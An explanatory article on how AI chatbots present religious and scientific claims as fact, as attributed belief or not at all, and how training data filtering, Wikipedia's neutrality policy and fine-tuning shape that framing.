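# Religion and science in AI models: what is stated as fact and what as belief

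## Presenting a claim as fact, as belief, or not at all

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of human writing to produce text. Their answers about religion usually differ in form from their answers about science. A chatbot will state as fact that the universe is 13.8 billion years old, but it will write that *Christians believe* Jesus rose from the dead. Epistemic framing is whether an answer presents a claim as fact, attributes it to somebody, hedges it or leaves it out.

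A model asked "How did humans come to exist?" might reply that humans evolved from earlier primates and that our species, *Homo sapiens*, appeared in Africa roughly 300,000 years ago. This is a plain assertion, because the model states the claim in its own voice, as true. The reader is left thinking that the matter is settled and isn't told that anyone disagrees. A religious claim such as "God made the first man from clay" would also be a plain assertion if a chatbot gave it in reply to the question alone.

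A chatbot could instead reply that Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that God created Adam, the first man. This is attribution, which means reporting what a group believes or teaches without saying whether the group is right. In ordinary speech, though, attribution is not quite neutral. Someone who says "Anna thinks the shop is open" has usually chosen not to say that it is open. Likewise, "biologists believe that humans evolved" is true, but it makes evolution, which is usually stated as fact, sound less certain than it is.

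If someone preparing a Sunday-school lesson asks how humans came to exist in Genesis, "God formed Adam from the dust of the ground and breathed life into him" is a good reply, even without "Christians believe" in front. It is an answer within a framework, meaning that it takes the tradition's assumptions as given because the question does. Similarly, a lawyer can explain what a foreign country's law forbids without anyone thinking the lawyer endorses it. But without the question, the reply looks like a plain assertion of fact, so anyone who reads or scores it alone may misjudge it.

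Omission is harder to spot. The reply about primates and Africa did not mention God, so it asserted one claim while omitting others. A reply that gave only the Genesis account would likewise omit evolution. Readers aren't told whether the missing claim is true, and may infer that it is irrelevant or never think of it.

Religion is often irrelevant to a question, such as one about tax forms. Other cases are less obvious. In an interview with Sinai and Synapses, an organisation concerned with religion and science, the computer scientist David Wingate gives the example of somebody asking how to comfort a friend after a loss. He grants that the question is not directly about religion, but points out that religions have thought a great deal about grief and life after death. His team took this and its other questions from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot. The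 Catholic Times reported that a consortium of four American universities calls leaving religion out of such answers "omissive bias" and has audited models for it. Whether a given omission counts as bias depends on who decides what is relevant, which is a large part of the dispute.

### Sorting the claims

Whether to present a claim as fact, as belief, or not at all depends on the particular claim. The labels "religious" and "scientific" are too broad to determine which is right.

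Some religious teaching makes empirical claims that conflict with science. Geologists estimate from radioactive decay in meteorites and old rocks that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Young-earth creationists estimate 6,000 to 10,000 years from the days of creation and the genealogies in Genesis. The two figures cannot both be true, and anyone can inspect the evidence that bears on which one is. The conflict is between geology and one way of reading Genesis, rather than between science and religion in general, since many religious bodies, including the Catholic Church, do not teach a young Earth.

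Historical claims about religious figures and texts vary widely in how well the evidence supports them. Nearly all historians, Christian or not, accept that the Roman governor Pontius Pilate had Jesus crucified. The Roman historian Tacitus, who had no sympathy for Christians, reported the execution early in the second century. In the Book of Exodus, some 600,000 men leave Egypt with their families, but archaeologists have found no trace of a migration on that scale, and most doubt that it happened. The resurrection is harder to classify. It is a claim about an event at a particular time and place, but how a historian judges the testimony depends heavily on whether that historian thinks miracles are possible, which historical method cannot decide.

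Metaphysical claims, such as that there is a God or an afterlife, are about what exists beyond anything observation could settle. Philosophers have argued over both for centuries without agreeing. Denials of these claims are metaphysical too, so a chatbot that writes "there is no life after death" is not reporting a scientific finding. Similarly, "humans evolved" is biology, but "humans evolved, so nobody intended them to exist" adds a metaphysical claim that is not part of biology and that the many believers who accept evolution reject. Some philosophers argue that scientific findings make God's existence more or less probable, but a reader can accept the findings without accepting those arguments.

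Moral claims don't fit a simple division between scientific fact and religious belief. Religious traditions teach that it is wrong to charge interest, eat certain animals or divorce, and a chatbot will probably attribute these teachings to the traditions. But no experiment shows that slavery is wrong either, and few people would want a chatbot to say only that abolitionists believe it is. So if it is appropriate for a chatbot to say outright that slavery is wrong, the reason cannot be that science has established it.

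A claim about what a religious tradition teaches can be true or false whether or not the teaching itself is true. The Catholic doctrine of the Immaculate Conception, for example, holds that Mary was free of original sin from the moment of her own conception, but many people think it means that she was a virgin when she conceived Jesus. A Catholic and an atheist can agree that this is a mistake, so a model can present the correct definition as fact without taking a position on whether the doctrine is true.

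A model that attributes a religious claim to a group avoids taking sides on whether the claim is true, but it can still be wrong about what the group teaches or believes. "Christians believe that the Earth is 6,000 years old" misdescribes many Christians. "Muslims believe that music is forbidden" presents one position in a long disagreement among Muslim scholars as the view of all Muslims.

A single religious text also contains more than one kind of claim. In the Second Book of Kings, the Assyrian king Sennacherib invades Judah, and its king, Hezekiah, pays a tribute that includes thirty talents of gold. Sennacherib's inscriptions record the same campaign, in 701 BCE, and the same thirty talents of gold, though the two accounts disagree about the amount of silver. A chatbot can therefore state the invasion as fact, as it would any other event of that century. One chapter later, an angel kills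 185,000 Assyrian soldiers in a night, an event that has no comparable corroboration. A chatbot that presented everything in the book as fact, or everything in it as belief, would misrepresent the evidence for one of these events.

Scientific claims also vary in how certain they are. The claim that humans share ancestors with the other apes is about as secure as any in biology. Researchers still dispute which known fossil species were our direct ancestors, so if a chatbot names one without a hedge, its answer goes beyond the fossil evidence. Physicists do not know what dark matter is made of, and there are several competing accounts of how life began. To be accurate, claims about such questions may need a hedge or even an attribution, such as "one group of researchers argues".

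An episode from October 2026 shows how easily these kinds of claim are confused. A user of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the "fake gods" from an image. The Catholic Herald's *Grok AI affirms the divinity of Christ* (2026) reports that Grok removed other figures, left Jesus in and told the user that he was not a "fake god". IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Chatbot Stated Jesus Did Not Qualify as a Fake God* (2026) adds that Grok defended the choice by citing historical sources and Christian claims, while saying that it had no religious beliefs of its own. Historical sources are good evidence that Jesus lived, but they do not show that he was a god, which is a metaphysical question. The Christian claims show only what Christians believe. The disclaimer brings the reply closer to attributing the belief to Christians, but the edited image carries no such qualification. This seems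 close to stating a religious claim as fact, which makes it an exception to the usual pattern.

### Where the framing comes from

Several stages of training and deployment shape how a model frames an answer. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and picks up its phrasing as well as its content. The text for o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of 2025, came from the public internet, partner organisations, users, human trainers and researchers, according to company documentation quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples, ratings or written principles, which shapes how it answers. Developers often steer this training with scores from a reward model, a second model trained on comparisons between answers. Some of the principles come from a model specification, a published document on how the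 developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Anthropic trains Claude to critique and revise its answers against the constitution's principles, as Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains. Finally, whoever deploys the model can add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that precedes the conversation and that the user usually never sees. A company with a Bible-study app might use one to make a general-purpose model answer as an evangelical teacher would, and users would then get answers within that framework even if their questions didn't specify one.

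Readers can rarely tell from the wording of a single answer which of these stages produced it. Grok's reply about Jesus could reflect its training text, a preference that fine-tuning strengthened, an instruction in its system prompt, or how the user phrased the request.

### How often people ask

OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) gives the fullest account of the company's analysis, which covers September 2025 to September 2026. About 45% of the requests concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, or very roughly 31 million and 24 million a week. Hinduism followed with 4%, Judaism with 2% and Buddhism with 1%. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rose around Easter.

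These are shares of requests, not of believers. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some requests may come from people trying to learn about other faiths. Neither news report explains how OpenAI decided that a request was about religion, or how it classified a request that compared two religions. The five named religions add up to 86%, which leaves nearly ten million requests a week for everything else. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, finds that the company's report doesn't explain how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism and Witchcraft. This concern is reasonable because a request about a solstice ritual or a tarot card could easily be classified as folklore or entertainment, and the published total would then be too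 low for the groups that are already hardest to see in it.

OpenAI does describe the samples for its general usage research. *How people are using ChatGPT* presents a study of 1.5 million conversations, and the statistics in *Signals individual data* come from a sample of messages on accounts that individuals manage, excluding enterprise use. The religion analysis is separate and may not have used either sample. If it left out institutional accounts, it would miss some use by religious schools and congregations. Either way, a count of ChatGPT requests does not cover other companies' chatbots.

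Seventy million requests a week about religion would be about 0.4% of ChatGPT's total traffic. The United Nations University article *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts that total at more than 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 17.5 billion a week. The comparison is loose because the total is older than the religion figure and counts messages, which may not be the same as requests.

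The purpose of these requests matters more for framing than their number. Some 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts and another 16 million were about understanding practices and holidays, which together make up over half of the total. Many of these must be questions about what a text contains or what a tradition requires, which a model can answer correctly or incorrectly without judging whether the religion is true. Among requests about Christianity, nearly half concerned Bible passages and 13% concerned worship, sermons or church practices. Another group, about as large as the one on practices, concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance, where metaphysical and moral claims are much harder to avoid. OpenAI sorted requests by purpose and not by type of claim, so its categories only roughly match these distinctions.

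The company's researchers also wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". This principle is fairly easy to apply to the existence of God, where a chatbot can attribute views to those who hold them or answer within the framework the user has set. It is less helpful on the age of the Earth. A chatbot that gives the geologists' figure in effect rules against a young-earth creationist's reading of Genesis, but declining to give it would withhold a well-supported fact.

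The figure of 70 million probably also excludes most of the cases in which omission matters. For example, a count of requests about religion would be unlikely to include a question about how to comfort a grieving friend, because the person asking has not mentioned religion.

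## How training text sets the default

A model has habits of phrasing before anyone instructs it about religion. During pretraining, it processes text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A program then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. Geology pages state the age of the Earth outright, so the model becomes likely to continue "The Earth is" with a plain statement of its age. Encyclopedia entries on Easter tend to put "Christians believe" before statements about the resurrection, so the model learns that phrasing too.

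Creeds, hymns and sermons state the resurrection as fact, and a pretrained model also learns to write that way. It will probably continue "Brothers and sisters, on this Easter morning" in a preacher's voice. It will more likely follow "What is Easter?" with text in the style of a reference page, because that is where such questions usually appear with answers. The default framing therefore depends on how much of each kind of writing is in the training text and which kind the user's question resembles.

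### From web pages to a corpus

Most training text comes from the web, often from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes an archive of web pages. Companies rarely disclose in detail how they turn such an archive into a corpus, so the best evidence comes from open research. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Simple cleaning rules and the removal of duplicates left 200 billion, and each quality filter then selected about 30 billion. The models were small, and a commercial developer would use far more text. But under 2% of the original tokens reached a model, so the rules for dropping text greatly affect what a model is trained on.

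Languages are unevenly represented in a web crawl even before anyone filters it. W3Techs (2026) finds English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it can identify, followed by Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%. Those figures count websites, not the pages in a crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* combines Common Crawl's own statistics for a 2026 crawl with approximate numbers of speakers. Cherokee, Kashmiri and Swati are each listed at 0.0000% of that crawl, the same as the extinct languages Gothic and Sumerian.

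Developers then sort pages with software that predicts each page's language, and they may drop a page if the prediction is too uncertain. An English sermon with long quotations in Arabic or Sanskrit could fail this test, though it is hard to say how often this happens. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of software, covers 109 languages, a small fraction of the languages people speak.

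Developers then remove unwanted text, such as spam, pornography and repeated pages. Removing repeats may reduce the amount of scripture, since many websites carry the same verses. Filters for offensive language can also remove more than their designers intend. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) found that web documents on sensitive subjects were unusually likely to be of high quality, because many were news reports about war and protest, and that toxicity filters can remove them. These filters might also remove passages about hell or holy war, but the paper did not test this.

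Some developers deliberately remove religious text. *Suri* (2024), a dataset for training models to write long texts, excluded any article in which more than 0.05% of the words came from a dictionary of religious words. Two such words would exclude a 2,000-word article, whether it was a sermon or a history of a cathedral. The stated aim was variety, because the web collection contained a great deal of news and religion. Suri is a fine-tuning dataset, so it shows that this crude filter exists, but not that developers filter pretraining text in the same way.

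### Scoring documents for quality

Designers build a quality filter by choosing reference text they consider good and training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to recognise similar text. The classifier scores every document in the crawl, and the filter removes those that score below a threshold.

One of the scores in *Suri* has a simple formula:

s(d) = log( p(d) / q(d) )

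Here p(d) is the probability of document d according to a model of the words and word pairs in books, and q(d) is its probability according to a similar model of the web source. *Suri* kept only documents that scored above zero, meaning they looked more like books than like the rest of the source. It also measured how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicted each document and rejected those at both extremes. Neither score measures whether a document is true. A prayer full of "thee" and "thou" could do badly on the second because those words are rare in an encyclopedia.

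Wettig and colleagues studied two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that predicts how Llama-3-70B, a larger model, would rate a web page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext looks for words and word pairs typical of a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. It therefore favours web pages that resemble chatbot conversations, and it can pass an older model's phrasing on to a newer one. With both filters, Wettig and colleagues took the highest-scoring documents until they had enough text.

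A filter can strongly change the mix of religious text, even if it wasn't designed with religion in mind. In an invented example, a crawl contains 40 devotional documents, such as prayers and sermons, and 60 encyclopedic documents on religion. The filter keeps 5% of the devotional documents and 40% of the encyclopedic ones, leaving 2 and 24, so the devotional share falls from 40% to about 8%. If 95% of the encyclopedic documents but only 5% of the devotional ones attribute religious claims to believers, filtering raises the share of documents with attribution from 59% to 88%.

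In the same example, religion's share of the corpus can grow even though the filter removes 38 of the 40 devotional documents. If the filter keeps 26 of the 100 documents on religion but only 15 of every 100 documents overall, that share grows by almost three-quarters.

### What the filters keep

Religion's share does grow in practice. Wettig and colleagues labelled each page separately by topic and format, then compared the cleaned crawl with what each filter selected.

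| Share of text | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Format: knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Format: personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Format: audio transcripts | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |

The cleaned crawl contains slightly more text on religion than on science and technology, so a shortage of religious text probably doesn't explain why models attribute religious claims. Both filters increase religion's share, but they increase science's share more. Given how much text FineWeb-Edu kept overall, these shares imply that it retained about a quarter of the text on religion and 58% of the text on science and technology. *Data, Data Everywhere* similarly found that explanatory and news articles on science and health were the most likely to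 count as high quality.

Apart from filtering, developers can give chosen topics or sources extra weight. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of topics that would most improve scores on two common question-answering benchmarks. Their recommended mix was 25.5% science and technology and 3.2% religion. A developer who followed it would reduce the share of religious text just by trying to do well on tests that contain little about religion.

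Format probably affects framing more than topic does. The researchers define knowledge articles as neutral, objective writing from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or another reputable source. FineWeb-Edu kept about 63% of this text but only 11% of personal blogs. If religious pages follow the general pattern, the filter keeps a larger share of writing about a religion than of writing by people who practise it, by a margin close to that in the invented example. DCLM-fasttext kept about 31% of audio transcripts, which could include recorded sermons, and about 29% of knowledge articles. Whether quality filtering works against devotional text therefore depends on the filter.

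These estimates are indirect because the published shares do not separate devotional from encyclopedic pages. A religious blog, for example, might contain a prayer or a dispassionate account of church history. Filtering may also put congregations at a disadvantage. *AboutMe* (2024) ran common filters on websites whose owners describe themselves and found that individuals' sites generally scored higher than those of organisations with the same interests. If that holds for religion, a parish website would tend to score below a personal site on the same subject.

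### Scripture, sermons and oral traditions

In many languages, most of the text available online is scripture. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, over half the documents come from Bible websites or Wikipedia and its sister sites, and most of this is Bible text. *Modeling the Sacred* (2024) quotes language researchers who call the Bible "often the only resource available for many languages". The religious text used to train *SERENGETI* (2022), a set of models for African languages, came from Bibles, Qurans, the Book of Mormon and the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses.

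A corpus of this kind states Christian claims as fact and may contain almost nothing about local religious traditions. A chatbot won't necessarily assert Christian teaching in those languages, because a multilingual model also carries over what it learned from English. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) trained speech-recognition models on readings of the New Testament and found only slight religious bias in their output. But those models transcribe speech, so they have much less room for bias than a chatbot does.

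Even in English, some religious traditions have much less text than others. *Leveraging Domain Adaptation and Data Augmentation to Improve Qur'anic IR* (2023) describes Islamic text in English as hard to gather in large amounts and reports a collection of about 47 million words. About 28 million came from scholars' books on subjects such as Qur'an commentary and law, 4.8 million from fatwas (rulings by religious scholars) and 5.6 million from Wikipedia. The full amount is certainly larger than what this one project found, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of words in a web corpus.

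Sermons are harder to count because the format labels in *Organize the Web* have no category for them. A recorded sermon might be labeled as an audio transcript, and a written one as nonfiction or a blog post.

Oral traditions enter a corpus only after somebody writes them down. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study of conversations with a model trained on old text, notes that surviving writing over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. The person who recorded an oral tradition was often a missionary or an anthropologist, who would naturally write "the villagers believe" instead of telling the story as true. In such cases the attribution was already in the source before any filtering of the training data.

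### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Wikipedia has an influence out of proportion to its size. Many developers deliberately add it to their corpora, and some quality filters, including one in *Suri* and several that *AboutMe* simulates, use it as a standard for other text. Its volunteers work under a written rule about which claims to state as fact. Larry Sanger drafted the first version of that rule in 2000 for Nupedia, an earlier encyclopedia project, and added a version to Wikipedia in December 2001.

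Wikipedia's policy requires a "neutral point of view". Editors state uncontested facts from reliable sources in the encyclopedia's own voice, so they write that the sky is blue, not that a source believes it is. They attribute opinions to the people who hold them, and when reliable sources contradict each other on a serious matter, they treat the competing claims as opinions too. The rule also covers morality, so an article may report that a named person called genocide evil, but it may not say so itself. Most people would want a chatbot to be less strict than this and say that slavery is wrong.

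Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors weigh views by their prominence in reliable published sources, not by how common they are among the general public. Millions of people believe in a young Earth, but geologists do not debate it in their journals, so an article can give the Earth's age as 4.5 billion years without attribution. Similarly, articles on evolution need not each discuss the dispute with creationism. The policy also warns against false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Editors must identify a fringe theory as such and explain how experts have responded, and they may omit it where including it would give it undue weight. The main article on the Earth, for example, does not discuss modern belief in a flat Earth.

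The policy treats sacred texts as primary sources, to be read alongside modern works of history, archaeology and science. Articles should explain what motivates believers and how their beliefs developed. The policy gives an example sentence about an imaginary religion, in which some adherents believe something and consider it an original tenet, while others have changed their view under the influence of historians. An article can report believers' objections to this critical treatment if a reliable source records them. Under these rules, an article can state as fact what the Immaculate Conception means in Catholic doctrine, but not that the doctrine is true or false.

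Not all editors think the result is neutral. On the talk page for WikiProject Religion's *Style advice* (2012), one complained that a secular point of view had come to dominate articles on religion, at the expense of explaining religions as their followers understand them. This is one person's opinion, but the policy does give published scholarship more authority than a tradition's own account of its history. The policy is more even-handed on metaphysical claims, requiring attribution for both "there is a God" and "there is no God".

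Chatbots usually separate claims they assert from claims they attribute to others, much as Wikipedia's policy does. The resemblance suggests that Wikipedia is the cause but does not prove it. Newspapers and textbooks follow similar conventions, and the people who later rate a model's answers may prefer them too.

### What experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have changed only the religious text in a pretraining corpus and measured whether the model then presented religious claims as fact or as belief. The idea that the corpus influences this framing is an inference from how pretraining works and from experiments on related questions.

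Training text could explain a pattern reported in Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026). In an earlier study, people imagined a trusted expert calling the mechanism behind one of their beliefs "a mystery", and their confidence in their religious beliefs fell by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. When six models answered as particular participants from that study, their confidence in religious beliefs changed by only -0.25 to +0.09 points, although their confidence in scientific beliefs fell by at least a full point. Guan suggests that religious writing treats mystery as a respectable answer, while scientific writing treats it as a gap to close. But fine-tuning models to respect religious belief could produce the same result, and Guan's data cannot separate the two explanations. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning would help distinguish them.

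*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) puts more emphasis on training after pretraining. The 20 models it tested treated the same religions differently, which it takes as a sign that this later training shapes the answers. This is plausible but far from conclusive, since the models' developers may also have used different pretraining text.

Experiments show that training an existing model on new documents can change what it treats as true, though the model doesn't simply copy what the documents say. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that said the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics but repeatedly warned that the story was false. The models then answered as if Sheeran had won. The rate at which one large model treated the paper's invented claims as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. According to the news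 report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the effect persisted when the documents were labelled as fiction or came from an unreliable source.

If attribution were as easy to lose as those warnings, a model trained on "Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead" might learn only that Jesus rose from the dead. Chatbots do not usually answer that way, possibly because pretraining text contains the same claim in many forms. Some writers assert it and others attribute or deny it, whereas the experimental documents all gave the same account. *Believe It or Not* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. In its experiments, implanting a false fact depended heavily on documents that agreed with one another, and replacing the people and institutions behind the claim made little difference. Web pages largely agree about the age of the Earth,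 while Christian, Muslim and Jewish pages disagree about who Jesus was. This difference may partly explain why models state the Earth's age as fact but attribute claims about Jesus.

Devotional writing such as prayers and conversion stories is in the first person, so it may also shape a model's beliefs in a way that encyclopedic writing does not. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of about 14 to 23 percentage points in which beliefs six models chose, on test items at levels left out of training. Those beliefs were about the self, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with devotional text.

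Models trained on old text come closest to the missing experiment. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 reproduced the style of the period much better than a far larger modern one did, so the corpus affects phrasing. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, warn that ordinary fine-tuning brings modern perspectives back in, so they built their fine-tuning examples from words in pre-1913 documents. A few of their sample dialogues came from texts that included catechisms, whose answers state a church's teaching outright. Their tests covered general ability and knowledge of historical events, but not religion.

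*Introducing talkie* describes a model trained on text from before 1931 and a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on recent web pages. The twin is meant for controlled comparisons, according to its model card (talkie-lm, *talkie-web-13b-base*). Researchers could give both models the opening words of sentences about miracles, creation or the age of the Earth, then count how often each states the claim as fact and how often it attributes it to someone. No such test appears to have been published. It would not isolate the effect of religious content, because the two corpora also differ in other ways, including the state of science at the time and the balance of books and web pages. A cleaner test would train two models on modern text that differs only in how much of it is devotional.

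## How fine-tuning and hidden instructions change it

A pretrained model can write about the resurrection as a preacher, an encyclopedist or a sceptic would. Fine-tuning makes one of these styles the usual reply to a user's question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model, which has only had pretraining, treats an instruction as text to continue. If asked "What is Easter?", it might answer, or it might add more questions as if writing a quiz.

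Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out, so it isn't a removable layer on top of the pretrained model.

### Example answers

Developers usually begin fine-tuning by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next word, but now it learns from these example answers. If the examples answer questions about Easter with "Christians believe", the model will tend to do the same, even if nobody chose the examples with religion in mind.

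Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small open models through this step. They asked 550 questions on 11 contested topics, including religion and spirituality, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. They compared two sets of examples. The replies in WildChat, the collection of real conversations mentioned earlier, came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 72% of the relevant ones were neutral. In Alpaca, written by another OpenAI model, 67% were supportive.

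The models quickly took on the stance of their examples. Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach views on immigration, but training on WildChat raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on the subject by 38 percentage points. That probability came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca made neutral answers only 1 point more likely, but supportive answers 15 points more likely.

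Neutral examples don't necessarily teach a model to attribute beliefs to the people who hold them. Bhatia and colleagues took a closer look at 500 neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% gave a balanced answer. A model trained on them could learn to avoid religious questions instead of explaining what different groups believe.

### Comparisons and the reward model

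An example shows the model one good answer, but not which of two reasonable answers is better. Developers therefore ask raters to compare pairs of answers, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and a larger gap in A's favour means a higher chance. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

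In an invented example, raters compare two answers to "What happened on the first Easter?" Answer A is "Christians believe that Jesus rose from the dead", and answer B is "Jesus rose from the dead". If 70% of raters prefer A, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to fit their choices.

In the next step, optimisation, the chatbot model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone who asks the question, including people who agree with the 30% of raters who chose B. Those raters' disagreement only makes the gap between the scores smaller.

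Optimisation can also turn a 70% majority into near-unanimity. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the previous step's model. Fully optimising the trade-off between reward and penalty would multiply the odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If the model started out giving each answer half the time, it would end up giving A 70% of the time with β at 1, and more than 99.9% of the time with β at 0.1. Real training normally stops well short of this, so the calculation shows only the direction of the pressure.

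There is experimental evidence of this kind of amplification, though not for attribution itself. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 104 American survey questions on which the most common answer among evangelical Protestants fell on the opposite side from that of all other respondents. They trained three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, from 0% to 100% evangelical. On questions the training covered, the models leaned towards whichever group had supplied more of the answers, on average by 12 to 14 percentage points more than the training data did. On other questions they leaned the same way, but less than the data. The surveys covered public issues and personal beliefs generally, so the results concern a religious group's opinions more than religious doctrine.

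Amplification also occurred when Liu and colleagues trained only on example answers, so reward models are not the sole cause. It was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Smaller models trained on a leaning model's answers to unrelated tasks, including maths problems, also acquired some of its lean, and the effect was strongest for religion. A developer who uses another company's chatbot to write training examples might therefore give their own model the chatbot's slant on religion, even if none of the questions are about religion.

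Ordinary comparison data may affect religious framing less than the invented example implies. Bhatia and colleagues found that two popular datasets barely changed the stances that models had learned from example answers. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in length, tone or style, but hardly in stance. If few pairs set "Jesus rose" against "Christians believe that Jesus rose", raters have little chance to teach a model to prefer one over the other.

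Pairs of answers that do differ in stance can have a large effect. Bhatia and colleagues built such pairs and tested them with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. When the preferred answers supported religion, one Llama model's probability of a supportive answer on that topic rose by 43 points. When the researchers reversed the preferences, its probability of an opposed answer rose by 38 points. A standard method that uses a reward model moved the same model by at most 6 points. The paper reports much larger shifts for that method in models first trained on Alpaca, but it gives identical figures for two different models there, so at least one set must be wrong.

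These measurements only partly capture whether an answer presents a claim as fact or as belief. An answer can support religion by praising its role in people's lives while still attributing every doctrine to believers.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

Base models are hard to question, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. When Liu and colleagues gave their three base models multiple-choice questions, each model picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, which reflects the format rather than an opinion. Bhatia and colleagues avoided this problem by letting models write freely.

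Fine-tuning doesn't push every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences before and after fine-tuning. Llama models gave more weight to personal preferences after fine-tuning, and Qwen models moved slightly in the same direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral models became more inclined to follow the cultural norm. Many religious questions involve this conflict, such as whether to keep a fast that one's family observes, so two companies' models could plausibly give different advice despite similar pretraining text. No published study seems to have counted how often the same model asserts religious claims or attributes them to others before and after fine-tuning.

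### Raters and written principles

Developers disclose little about who their raters are. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a newspaper investigation that places Google's raters in the middle of a global supply chain, earning more than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá but far less than the engineers who design the models. The raters' religious backgrounds are not public, so outsiders can't check whether they resemble the people who use the chatbot.

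Some instructions to raters have leaked. Futurism describes safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to help train models such as Claude. The July 2024 version covers medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reports that xAI, which makes Grok, instructs its "tutors" in a training document to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Instructions can be openly ideological, but no rule on whether raters should favour "Jesus rose" or "Christians believe that Jesus rose" appears to have become public. If no such rule exists, raters would have to rely on general guidance about accuracy and respect, or on their own sense of how a good answer sounds.

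A model can also do the rater's job, scoring or comparing answers using principles the developer has written. Those judgments train a reward model or serve directly as the reward. If the chatbot revises its own answers, as Claude does in training, the revisions can serve as new examples. A single sentence in the principles could affect thousands of judgments, so its wording matters more than any one rater's opinion.

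Researchers have used this kind of feedback for religious questions. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) trained three models on 25,000 Arabic questions and answers, then on 5,000 more samples in Arabic and English. In the second stage, a much larger model scored the answers using a written prompt, to encourage good sourcing and discourage unsupported claims. Support here presumably means support from Islamic texts and scholarship. The same technique with a different prompt could reward attribution, or penalise any mention of religion.

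### Training for neutral answers

The most detailed public account of training a model to be neutral comes from Google. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to give short, informative answers that covered several sides of a controversy. They adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but their definition puts scientific arguments on the same level as emotional or spiritual ones, which they acknowledge is "in stark contrast" with an encyclopedia's goal. They aimed to reduce polarisation by making sure people saw their own views represented.

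Four writers (one atheist, one Catholic, one Jewish and one Muslim) produced 300 pairs of questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. Several topics involved religion, including the teaching of creationism in schools, halal food in schools, taxes on churches and the words "under God" in the Pledge of Allegiance. The writers criticised each other's drafts and dropped an answer if they could not agree on it after two rounds of revision, so some of the cases where neutrality is hardest may be missing.

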